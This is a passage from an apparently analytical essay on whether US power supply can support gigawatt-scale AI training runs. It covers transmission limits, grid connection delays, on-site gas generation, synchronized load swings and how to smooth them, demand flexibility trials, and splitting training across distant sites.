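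Some of these campuses will be finished too late to train a model released in January 2028. EPRI's middle figure for that month is 1.4 GW, and the model would have been in training since about the middle of 2027. Fairwater Wisconsin and New Carlisle will be completed months after the release, and Hyperion may not be finished until the month of the release. Colossus 2 is the only campus in the table that already has enough power for such a run, and SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and Cursor. OpenAI, Google or Meta would have to finish a site early or train on several at once.

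EPRI's forecast range for a 2030 training run starts at about 4 GW, about 50% more than Fairwater Wisconsin will have, and no campus that Epoch AI tracks would reach it. The forecast could still be right, because the run would not need its power until mid-2029. At recent building speeds, a company could start work on the campus in mid-2027, so construction may not have begun. SpaceX already plans a 6 GW campus called Colossus 3 in Cochise County, Arizona, and says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades there, according to Voltgrid News. But if such projects were built at only a quarter of their announced power, even the 11 GW campus planned in Amarillo would have 2.75 GW, about as much as Fairwater.

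Developers can reach 4 GW by linking two campuses already under construction. Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico, both intended for OpenAI, should together have around 5 GW of facility power in 2028, although Microsoft will use part of the Wisconsin site. A single 9.5 GW run, EPRI's middle forecast for 2030, would be much harder to power. The five largest planned campuses on Epoch AI's list total 11 to 12 GW, so the run would need more than 80% of their combined power, and each campus belongs to a different company.

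## Why several gigawatts are hard to supply at one site

The largest AI campus under construction should have about 2.7 GW of facility power in 2028, but EPRI's forecasts for a single training run in 2030 start at about 4 GW. A campus big enough for such a run would need all of that power at one site. According to Epoch AI, John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Several separate limits make this difficult, and most of them concern how long things take to build.

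### Power plants and their spare capacity

The largest power plant in the United States, the Grand Coulee Dam in Washington State, has a capacity of 6.8 GW. Ostrovsky infers that a single data center can't grow much beyond that, since a 10 GW run would need more power than any American plant can generate. This limit applies only to a campus supplied by one plant, and a campus on the grid can draw on many. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reports that the nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia had about 5 GW of peak capacity from the grid in 2024, and projects about 10 GW there by 2030. Those data centers are spread across a region, so the figures show what a regional grid can supply but are weaker evidence about what a single campus can get.

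Spare power at existing plants is a tighter limit. At least 27 US plants have more than 2.5 GW of capacity, but long-term contracts probably cover much of their output. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 MW from the 2.5 GW nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 MW, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs.

Some gas plants stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI compared each plant's capacity with its average output in 2024 and found that the best candidate was Rock Springs in Maryland, which has 779 MW to spare and generates only 2% of what it could over a year. A site between two neighboring plants could get slightly more power. Epoch AI lists a pair in Sayreville, New Jersey, about a kilometer apart, with a combined 895 MW to spare. But such plants run when local demand peaks, so a data center could not count on their power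 at those hours unless it reduced its own load. A campus of several gigawatts therefore needs new power plants, or a grid that can bring in power from many existing ones.

### The lines into the site

The highest-capacity alternating-current lines in the United States operate at 765 kilovolts (kV). Epoch AI puts the limit of a corridor with two such circuits at 6 to 7 GW over long distances. The limit follows from a standard approximation for the power that an alternating-current line carries:

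power = V<sub>S</sub> × V<sub>R</sub> × sin *δ* ÷ X.

V<sub>S</sub> and V<sub>R</sub> are the voltages at the sending and receiving ends. X is the line's reactance, a kind of resistance to alternating current that increases with length. The angle *δ* is how far the voltage cycle at the sending end runs ahead of the one at the receiving end. The line carries its maximum power at 90 degrees and can't exceed that amount even for a moment. MISO's *Discussion of Legacy, 765 kV, and HVDC Bulk Transmission* (2023), a presentation from the grid operator for much of the central United States, describes a safety rule that keeps the angle below 44.5 degrees, which leaves a 30% margin below maximum power. Shorter lines reach a limit on voltage drop before they reach the angle limit.

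One 765 kV circuit can carry about 6.6 GW before its wires overheat, but the safe load falls with distance, to about 6 GW over 70 miles and 3 GW over 220 miles. At 300 miles it is roughly the line's surge impedance loading, a standard reference level that the utility AEP (2023) puts at 2,380 MW. Two circuits could carry 6 GW over 220 miles but only 4.8 GW over 300, so Epoch AI's figure is about right for around 200 miles.

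US grid planners have to prepare for the loss of up to two of these lines. A 6 GW campus supplied from 220 miles away would need four lines instead of two if it had to keep running at full load after losing two.

A developer can avoid much of this by building close to the power plants, where each line can carry more power. Direct-current lines also avoid the angle limit, and Epoch AI notes that some in other countries carry over 10 GW. MISO estimates that a 6 GW direct-current line costs $3.2 billion more than a 765 kV line, which is about 2% of the cost of a 6 GW data center at $29 billion per gigawatt. Texas is planning a 765 kV network. In December 2025, the staff of ERCOT, the state's grid operator, asked its board to endorse one part of the network with 1,109 miles of new line, according to ERCOT's *AEP Texas, CPS Energy, Oncor and CNP Texas 765-kV STEP Eastern Backbone* (2025). Such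 lines can make larger sites possible, but a US transmission line typically takes about ten years to complete.

### Connection queues and the utility's risk

Before a utility connects a large customer, its planners study which lines and transformers it needs to add or enlarge. Epoch AI found that requests for more than 200 MW took over 55 months to process. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, reports waits of up to seven years in Virginia, and Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports waits of up to a decade in extreme cases. A developer that applied in December 2026 and waited 55 months would get its connection in July 2031, two years too late to train a model for release in January 2030.

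Speculative requests lengthen the wait for a grid connection. Large customers were seeking 63 GW from ERCOT at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025. By spring 2026 they were seeking more than 400 GW, with some single loads above 1 GW, according to Kang (2026), who works on grid stability at ERCOT. That is almost a third of all US generating capacity, requested in one state, and much of the planned load will surely never be built. A serious project can sometimes connect much faster than average. Amazon's New Carlisle site went from fields to a gigawatt of grid power in about two years, although Amazon may have applied long before construction began.

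The utility also takes a financial risk. It may build lines and power plants for one customer, expecting to recover the cost over decades, then lose that customer if demand for AI falls or the company goes bankrupt. Epoch AI argues that utilities would rather serve several smaller data centers in different regions, because a lost customer would then be easier to replace. Epoch also suggests this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger companies to build their data centers.

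Utilities can shift much of that risk to the developer. AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023, when it anticipated 30 GW of additional load. It resumed in July 2025 with terms that make a data center pay for at least 85% of its requested capacity for 12 years. The owner of a 5 GW campus would owe payments on 4.25 GW even if the buildings stood empty. These terms cut the utility's pipeline of requests from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), so developers were unwilling to commit to paying for more than half of the original demand. The utility still bears the risk that a customer can't pay. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that S&P recently lowered its rating of Oracle, OpenAI's partner on its Stargate campuses, to one step above junk because of Oracle's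 data center spending.

### Losing a large load

Generation and consumption on a grid have to match at every moment. If a large customer disconnects without warning, the surplus power raises the grid's frequency, and generators may shut down to avoid damage. In December 2022 a transformer failure in west Texas caused nearly 400 crypto miners, data centers and oil and gas facilities to disconnect. This left a surplus of nearly 1,700 MW, about 5% of total demand, according to McLaughlin of Reuters. ERCOT has identified at least 26 sudden disconnections of data centers or crypto miners since 2023.

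ERCOT calculates that the Texas grid can lose at most 3,200 MW of load at once and keep its frequency stable. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identifies four groups of large customers whose lost load could exceed this limit after a single voltage disturbance if they used all their approved capacity. None of the groups used that much in June 2026, but ERCOT may restrict them if they grow.

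A 4 GW campus in Texas could exceed the threshold by itself. But the threshold applies only to load that would disconnect during a brief voltage dip, so a developer can build a campus that large and still meet it by installing equipment that keeps the computers running through the dip. Texas also has its own grid, separate from the country's two other main grids. The eastern grid is several times larger and should tolerate a larger loss of load.

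### Limits of time

Physics limits how much power one line can carry over a given distance, but not how many lines or power plants can serve a campus. With ten years' notice, a developer could probably supply 10 GW to one site. The forecasts for 2030 leave much less time. The table applies typical lead times, mostly from Epoch AI's 2024 article, to work that starts in December 2026.

| What the campus needs | Typical time | Ready |
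|---|---|---|
| New long-distance transmission line | About 10 years | 2036 |
| Power station of more than 3 GW | About 5 years | Late 2031 |
| Grid connection of more than 200 MW | Over 55 months | Mid-2031 or later |
| Large transformers | Up to 2 years | By late 2028 |
| Ordinary gas or solar plant | Under 2 years | By late 2028 |
| Data center campus of 1 GW | 2 years or less | By late 2028 |

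A training run for a model released in January 2030 would need power by about mid-2029, so only the last three would be ready. A developer that hasn't already secured a large grid connection therefore has a strong reason to generate its own power. But the figure for gas plants is now optimistic, because Thomas reports that some customers are waiting until the early 2030s for the large, efficient turbines that utilities normally buy.

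### What a gigawatt of on-site generation takes

Data center developers have turned to smaller machines that they can get sooner, including gas-fueled piston engines and turbines derived from aircraft engines. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days, while a heavy-duty turbine takes one to two years.

Small machines also make backup cheaper. A data center without a grid connection needs spare generators to keep running during repairs and breakdowns. The table shows how many machines would deliver 1 GW, and the total installed capacity with two spares. The ratings come from Thomas.

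| Machine | Power of each | Number for 1 GW | Number with two spares | Total capacity with two spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar G3516 piston engine | About 2 MW | 500 | 502 | 1.00 GW |
| Jenbacher J624 piston engine | 4.5 MW | 223 | 225 | 1.01 GW |
| GE TM2500 trailer-mounted turbine | 35 MW | 29 | 31 | 1.09 GW |
| GE LM6000 turbine | 47 MW | 22 | 24 | 1.13 GW |
| Heavy-duty turbine | 400 MW | 3 | 5 | 2.00 GW |

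Two spares would not be enough for a plant with hundreds of engines, since more than two would often be out of service at once. Real plants may have far larger margins. GW Ranch, a campus that Amazon plans in Pecos County, Texas, has a permit for 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 7.65 GW, but the permit describes a delivered output of 5 GW, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*. That is 1.53 GW of turbines for each gigawatt delivered. At full rating, 23 of the turbines could deliver 5 GW, so the other 12 presumably cover maintenance, breakdowns and output lost in hot weather.

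The plant also needs a large supply of gas. The GW Ranch permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Burning a thousand cubic feet of natural gas releases about 121 pounds, so the permit corresponds to

33 million tons × 2,000 pounds ÷ 121 pounds ÷ 365 days ≈ 1.5 million thousand cubic feet a day,

or 1.5 billion cubic feet. If that covers all 35 turbines running all year, each gigawatt of output burns about 200 million cubic feet a day. Few sites have a pipeline with that much to spare, and a new one brings back the permitting problems that the developer hoped to avoid. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus for Oracle and OpenAI, which could delay the project by years. The campus was to run on 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

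Equipment prices are a much smaller obstacle. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Abilene campus, ordered 29 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.21 GW for $1.25 billion, or about $1 billion per gigawatt. With proportionally as much spare capacity as GW Ranch, the price would be about $1.6 billion per gigawatt delivered, roughly 5% of the cost of the data center and its computers. But turbines are scarce. Crusoe ordered these from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator, and Crusoe's chief executive said the company had already bought all the turbines it could get. Fuel cells are scarce too. Bloom Energy, which is due to supply Project Jupiter, makes about 1 GW a year and hopes to reach 2 GW by the end of 2026. Even at the higher rate, Project Jupiter alone would take more than a year of Bloom's output.

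Reliability is harder to judge. Axios reports that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. At a smaller off-grid site in Virginia, the gas turbines stopped for 24 hours and the operator had to run diesel generators. Thomas argues that training tolerates such interruptions better than serving users does, because a training run can resume from its last saved state. A campus that only trained models could therefore have fewer spare generators, but most of the largest campuses also serve users or may need to later.

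### Which off-grid gigawatts are being built

In October 2025 Epoch AI wrote that it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Three months later, Uptime Institute reported 45 GW of proposed on-site power across seven campuses. Developers had announced all seven between December 2024 and August 2025, so Epoch AI had either missed them or didn't consider them serious. The table shows how far the main projects, including some that Uptime Institute did not list, had come by late 2026.

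| Project | On-site power | Customer | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven, for Colossus 2 | 1.78 GW in July 2026 | SpaceXAI | Operating |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | 2.58 GW planned | OpenAI | Campus under construction; full air permit in November 2026 |
| GW Ranch, Texas | 5 GW planned | Amazon | Land clearing in July 2026 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW planned | OpenAI, Oracle | No gas pipeline after July 2026 rejection |
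| Chevron plant near Pecos, Texas | 2 GW planned | Microsoft | State vote on hearing requests due 16 December 2026 |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | 4.5 GW planned | Amazon in talks in August 2026 | First power expected in 2027, the rest by 2029 |
| Project Matador, Texas | 11 GW planned | None in June 2026 | No noticeable construction for months |

Fermi America's website describes Project Matador as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found little activity there in satellite images, because the company had no tenant. Frontier is much further along. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that Frontier's new permit allows 620 gas engines and replaces one that covered less than half of what the campus needs. The first phase of GW Ranch will have 1.3 GW from 21 turbines and is expected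 to be finished in 2028, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Behind-the-Meter Power Generation Increasingly Prevalent at U.S. Data Centers*. Those turbines are rated at 62 MW each, far below the average of 219 MW in GW Ranch's permit, so the design may have changed.

National totals are growing quickly, but the rate is uncertain. In June 2026 Thomas counted about 90 GW of planned on-site generation at US data centers, with 2 GW operating and 1.1 GW under construction. In November Newsroom America reported newer Cleanview figures of more than 115 GW planned, 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Between those two reports, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) stated that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Applied to the June figures, that growth would give about 4 GW in each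 category, so Cleanview probably changed what it counts when it introduced a new tracker. Its June report already used "under construction" in two ways, for 1.1 GW of generating equipment and for 7.8 GW of projects where work had begun on any part of the campus.

By either count, several gigawatts of on-site power are already operating across data centers, but Southaven is the only single AI campus to have passed 1 GW. All the on-site plants operating at US data centers in November could together have supplied about one 5 GW campus, with no spare capacity.

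Several developers still plan to join the grid later and will use on-site generation in the meantime. Amazon says it designed GW Ranch to join when a connection becomes available, and Meta expects its generators in El Paso, Texas, to run off-grid for their first five years. BloombergNEF warns that developers may find it cheaper to keep running their gas plants once they have paid for them.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

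Epoch AI estimated in August 2024, before most of this construction began, that by 2030 a training run could probably get 1 to 5 GW at a single site, or 2 to 45 GW from a network of data centers across the United States.

Epoch AI based its range for a single site mainly on existing plans, from Amazon's 960 MW nuclear contract to a 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering. It checked the range against Ketchum's remarks and data center growth in Northern Virginia. It thought a local power supply was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, because a campus using that much would need about as much power as all of Northern Virginia's data centers.

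For the distributed network, it started with the electricity available to all US data centers:

- **Total capacity.** Data centers used a little over 20 GW on average, typically 40 to 60% of their capacity, so they had about 40 GW of capacity. At 15% growth a year, this would reach about 90 GW by 2030.
- **Capacity for AI.** Other uses would grow by 8% a year, from 37 to 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
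- **Capacity for one run.** The largest company might have 33% of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for a single run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

The result is very sensitive to the growth rate, because the capacity left for AI is the difference between two larger numbers. The same steps give about 3 GW for the largest run if total capacity grows 10% a year and about 16 GW if it grows 20%. Epoch AI estimated a supply of 2 to 45 GW after allowing for uncertainty in this and the other inputs. It expected the largest run to need 6 GW if compute continued to grow fourfold a year.

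The 30 GW estimate of AI capacity already looks much too low, since Ostrovsky forecasts 100 GW for US AI data centers. The assumption that a developer would use 80% of its capacity for one run looks much too high, since GPT-4.5 used about a fifth to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet and GPT-6 Astra used a smaller share. If one company has a third of the 100 GW and uses a fifth of its share for one run, that run gets about 7 GW, so the two errors nearly cancel. A developer willing to use 80% could assemble 26 GW. Both results fall within the original range, but this is weak support for the estimate because the range spans a factor of more than 20.

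Colossus 2 is already well above the lower end of the single-site estimate, but no campus on Epoch AI's November list is due to reach 3 GW. GW Ranch could still reach 5 GW by the end of 2030, but Amazon would have to add 3.7 GW within about two years of finishing the first phase. In 2024, Epoch AI thought that no power station then planned in the United States was likely to support an on-site data center of more than 3 GW by 2030. Amazon's turbines in Pecos County, which were not public at the time, are now among the most likely to do so.

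## Sudden swings in a training load and how far it can be turned down

A developer that has secured enough power for one site must still draw it in a way the power system can tolerate. A conventional data center runs many unrelated tasks, so its total load changes slowly. The chips in a training cluster all work and wait at the same time, so its load can swing suddenly.

### Why the whole cluster rises and falls together

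In each step of pretraining, the chips compute at close to full power and then exchange their results. During the exchange, their arithmetic units do little work, and a GPU's power can fall almost to its idle level. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) describes dips at intervals of about one second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Power also dips when the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume after a failure.

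Developers shorten the dips in power by overlapping communication with computation, but usually can't remove them. Every chip in the run dips at the same moment, so the dips don't average out across a large cluster, and doubling the number of GPUs doubles the swing.

The International Energy Agency reports repeated swings in server load of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia analyzed power readings from a large job on H100 servers and found that most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes the same fluctuations in a 150 MW cluster of 83,000 GB200s.

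The IEA attributes rapid power swings to both training and inference, but Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference doesn't create similar patterns. Uptime Institute's claim is easier to explain, since users' requests arrive at different times. If it is right, a site that also serves users has smaller swings than one that only trains.

### One swing at a 1 GW site

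With the overheads used earlier, servers use about 63% of facility power, or 630 MW at a 1 GW site. If one run used all the servers, a 50% swing in their power would be about 310 MW. For a cluster the size of GPT-6 Astra's, it would be about 90 MW.

Power plants can't follow changes this fast. NVIDIA puts the time that generation takes to respond to a sudden rise in demand at between one and 90 minutes. In the first moments the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down when load rises and speed up when it falls. The grid's frequency changes with them:

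change in frequency ≈ normal frequency × change in power × duration ÷ (2 × energy stored in the generators' rotation).

Suppose the generators on a grid the size of Texas's store 200 gigawatt-seconds. If the site's load drops by 310 MW for one second, frequency rises by

60 Hz × 0.31 GW × 1 s ÷ (2 × 200 GW-seconds) ≈ 0.05 Hz.

A large grid can absorb that swing. ERCOT's limit for a sudden loss of load in Texas is more than eight times as large. A campus that runs only on its own gas plant would have much more trouble absorbing it. Turbines with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW might store 6 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, and the same swing would then move the frequency by more than 1.5 Hz.

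On a large grid, the repetition of power swings is more worrying than the size of any one swing. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* reports that demand in Britain jumped by about 1 GW at half-time in a Euro 2020 football match, as viewers switched on their kettles. That is three times the swing at a 1 GW training site, but grid operators know in advance when half-time will come. A training run with a two-second cycle would repeat its swing about 43,000 times a day. If the swings match the natural frequency of some part of the power system, each one can add to the one before.

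Choukse and colleagues list three ranges where this could happen:

| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of a grid, joined by long transmission lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants |
| About 7 to over 100 Hz | The shafts of turbines and generators, which twist back and forth |

The measured fluctuations of 0.2 to 3 Hz overlap the first two ranges. Choukse and colleagues also warn of fatigue or failure in turbine shafts, but most of the fluctuation they measured is too slow to cause this. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes additional, faster fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power part of each cycle, which would reach the range that affects the shafts.

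The closest precedent is from January 2019, when an unstable generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 MW that stopped only when the unit went out of service. It caused no serious disruption, but a 1 GW training site could drive a swing of about 300 MW. There is much less evidence that training clusters have already caused such events. Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing on the grid, but the report they cite dates from 2019, before clusters of this size existed.

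*AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) gives a blackout for millions of Americans as the worst case. Judging by ERCOT's limit, one 310 MW swing is far too small to cause that. A blackout of that size would take an unchecked resonance, or a disturbance that disconnected several large sites at once.

### What smoothing costs

A utility can limit how fast a site's load may change (in megawatts per second), how far it may swing, and how much of the fluctuation may fall at sensitive frequencies. The cheapest short-term way to comply with these limits is to run filler computations on the chips while they wait. Microsoft's version, Firefly, checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it occupied many of the servers' CPUs, and a fault in the filler program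 could crash the training job.

Meta's engineers found that starting and stopping filler work on command would require too many changes to their training software, so they run it continuously. It slows down when it detects that it is delaying the real work. The filler can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, or about 66 MW across the cluster. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%.

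Nvidia has also built power smoothing into the GB200. The operator can set how fast each GPU's power may rise or fall, a minimum power during a run, and how long the GPU stays at that minimum after work stops. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. That is the highest minimum the chip supports, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, so GPU power can vary by 20% of its rating. The built-in smoothing would not be enough if a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

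The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle gives this as a reason for using filler software instead. The more favorable estimate comes from a paper that Nvidia helped write, which also says that only years of use will settle the question.

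For a 100-day run on a 1 GW site, using 10.5% more energy would cost about $19 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 3 to 5% slowdown is more expensive. If the site costs $29 billion and lasts five years, the lost time is worth $50 million to $80 million, and the filler also uses extra electricity. Both costs are still small for a run of that size.

Batteries avoid the wasted energy by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they compute. To even out a 310 MW swing that repeats every two seconds, they would alternately absorb and supply 155 MW for one second each. That takes 43 kilowatt-hours of storage, less than many electric cars have, but delivering so much power so quickly is harder. Starts and stops need far more storage. Spreading the sudden loss of 630 MW over ten minutes would take about 50 megawatt-hours, over a thousand times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore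 recommend small batteries in the racks for the fast swings and limits on the GPUs for starts and stops. The IEA expects that data centers worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

### How much new load the grid could serve if it cut back

Smoothing makes a training load steadier, but utilities also want large customers to use less when the grid is short of power. Grids have enough power plants for the few hours of highest demand each year, so much of their generating capacity is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much new load could use this idle capacity if that load cut back during the peaks.

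They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions, which together serve 95% of US peak load. For each region they found the highest summer and winter peaks in that period and treated them as limits that total demand must not exceed. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted the energy it would have to give up to stay within the limit:

curtailment rate = energy given up in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours).

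Suppose a region's summer limit is 100 GW and the new load is 4 GW. When everyone else uses 98 GW, the new load has to drop to 2 GW. When they use 96 GW or less, it can run at full power. Norris and colleagues increased the new load until the curtailment rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen level. At 0.25%, the regions could serve 76 GW of new load, about 10% of the country's peak demand. At 0.5% they could serve 98 GW, and at 1%, 126 GW.

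A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to 22 hours a year without any power. The cuts would be spread over more hours than that, because the new load would keep at least half of its power in nearly 90% of the affected hours. The average cut would last 1.7 hours.

The 76 GW total is of little use for judging any one campus, because the method ignores transmission limits and how long power plants take to start. At the 0.25% rate, Southern Company's region, which includes Georgia Power, has room for 6.4 GW. Texas has room for 6.5 GW, where customers have asked to connect more than 400 GW. Data centers that opened since 2024 have already used some of the room in these figures.

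### Trials with mixed work

Two field trials have tested whether AI clusters can reduce their power use on request. Emerald AI, which makes the control software, ran both with partners that included Nvidia and EPRI. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, and *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

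| | Phoenix, May 2025 | London, reported in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 256 A100 GPUs | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 130 kilowatts |
| Work | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Training, fine-tuning and inference |
| Longer cuts | 25% for 3 hours | 10 to 40% for 2 to 10 hours |
| Fastest cut | Not tested | About 30% in 40 seconds |

In Phoenix, the software capped the GPUs' power, paused jobs or gave them fewer GPUs, depending on how much delay each job's owner would accept. Training jobs were allowed to lose up to half their speed and some inference jobs none, and all of them stayed within their limits. In London, the software didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish, and some requests came without warning, but the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets.

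Colangelo and colleagues argue that cuts of about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of new data centers. That would curtail 0.57% of the data centers' annual energy use, close to the 0.5% at which Norris and colleagues found room for 98 GW. But Norris and colleagues assume that the new load can fall by more than half in about a tenth of the affected hours, a deeper cut than either trial reported.

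The trials were also tiny compared with a 1 GW site, which is nearly 8,000 times the size of the London cluster. Neither cluster was devoted to a single run. The largest job in Phoenix used 64 GPUs, a quarter of that cluster's total.

### Whether a single run can comply

A synchronized run has no lower-priority jobs that the operator can slow down first. Ardestani and colleagues explain that throttling even one GPU slows the whole run, because the others have to wait for it. The operator must therefore reduce every chip's power equally or pause the run.

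Small power reductions slow training only slightly. Meta found that it could get 10% more computing from a fixed power supply by limiting GB200s to 960 watts instead of 1,200 and installing more of them. With typical overheads, about 13 to 15% more GPUs fit, which implies that each loses only 3 or 4% of its speed. A developer that applied the same limit during a grid emergency would cut the power of its computing equipment by about 11%.

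Deeper power cuts reduce performance more. A GB200's memory runs at full speed down to about 1,000 watts but is 15% slower at 800. Meta's GPUs normally run at 1,020 watts, so Meta has little room left to cut power without slowing them. In Phoenix, moderate power limits slowed pretraining more than other work.

Pausing a run can cut power much further. The run saves a checkpoint, lowers its power gradually and resumes after the emergency. Colangelo and colleagues treat the time this takes as negligible for jobs that last days or weeks, but a frontier cluster will take longer to restart than a 64-GPU job. If a run paused completely during every affected hour, the 22 hours would become at least 40, because the run would stop even when the grid needed only a partial cut.

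A developer can often reduce other loads instead of slowing the training run. Williams and colleagues moved 10% of the inference traffic at an Oracle cluster in Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. A large battery can also power the site through a short emergency. The one at Colossus 2 could power the whole campus for about 3.4 hours, enough to cover a typical cut of 1.7 hours without slowing any chips.

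OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, should have room for this approach. Georgia Power will supply about 3,200 MW under a 25-year agreement and can ask for reductions of up to 1,000 MW. A training run of up to 2.2 GW could then continue at full power while other work stopped. That is slightly more than the top of EPRI's forecast for the largest run in 2028. State regulators have approved the contract, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. The power will be delivered between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), so nobody has tested the arrangement yet.

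OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* extends the idea to the company's future campuses. In *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026), OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, recalled another large company defending 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, about a year earlier. He said he didn't think "anybody's doing that now".

### Idle chips against a later connection

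Based on Cleanview's estimate of data center revenue, 22 hours a year without power would cost a 1 GW site $25 million to $30 million. Waiting an extra year for a connection would cost about 400 times as much. Even if pauses and restarts took 100 hours a year, the site would lose only about 1% of its annual revenue.

The comparison overstates the cost of waiting if a developer hasn't bought its chips, because the developer can spend the money elsewhere or buy better chips later. A developer that already owns its chips has about $20 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt losing value in storage. Over a five-year life, the hardware loses $4 billion of value a year, compared with about $10 million for the 22 hours.

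So a developer should gladly accept cuts if they bring power even a few months sooner, but the utility has to offer that bargain, and only some do. Since 2022, ERCOT has had an interim process that can study large customers as flexible loads, and the California utility PG&E has a program that connects some customers faster if they cut back when the grid is constrained. Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data center companies are still looking for common operating rules. Geman notes that a Senate bill would explicitly allow states to make such cuts a condition of grid service.

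Flexibility helps most where the grid is short of power for a few hours a year. It helps much less where the local lines are too small, because a 5 GW campus that cuts back for 22 hours a year still needs lines that can carry 5 GW the rest of the time.

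## How one training run is split across distant sites

A developer that can't bring 5 GW to one campus can install the chips at several campuses, each with its own power supply, and train a single model on all of them. Each utility then serves a smaller load. But training across sites requires either a very fast network between them or a training method that needs less communication.

### Many copies of one model

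Engineers can divide a training run by splitting individual matrix multiplications among chips (tensor parallelism) or by giving different layers of the model to different chips (pipeline parallelism). Between distant sites the simplest approach is data parallelism, which divides the training text and leaves the model whole. Every site holds a complete copy of the model, and the run repeats four steps:

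1. The software divides the next batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity.
2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to improve the predictions.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them into an average.
4. Every site changes its weights according to that average, so all the copies are identical again.

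The time the exchange takes depends on the network's latency, which is the delay before a signal reaches the other end, and its bandwidth, which is the number of bits it carries per second. Latency grows with distance. Epoch AI calculates that a business internet connection with 10 gigabits per second of bandwidth and 100 milliseconds of latency could send the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in one second. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so their developers need dedicated fiber.

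Larger batches give more accurate gradients and let the sites exchange them less often for the same amount of text. Beyond the critical batch size, however, adding more text to each batch barely improves the gradient. Most of the additional computation is then wasted, so a developer can't avoid the network problem just by enlarging the batch.

### A ring of 23 sites

Epoch AI's 10 GW example, the run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, uses data parallelism across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near an existing gas plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber connects them. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives

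2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens ≈ 1.8 million updates,

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update.

The design allows the exchange to take 5% of that time, or about 240 ms. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through glass fiber, so the latency of the whole ring is 24 ms. The switches at all 23 sites add less than a millisecond in total.

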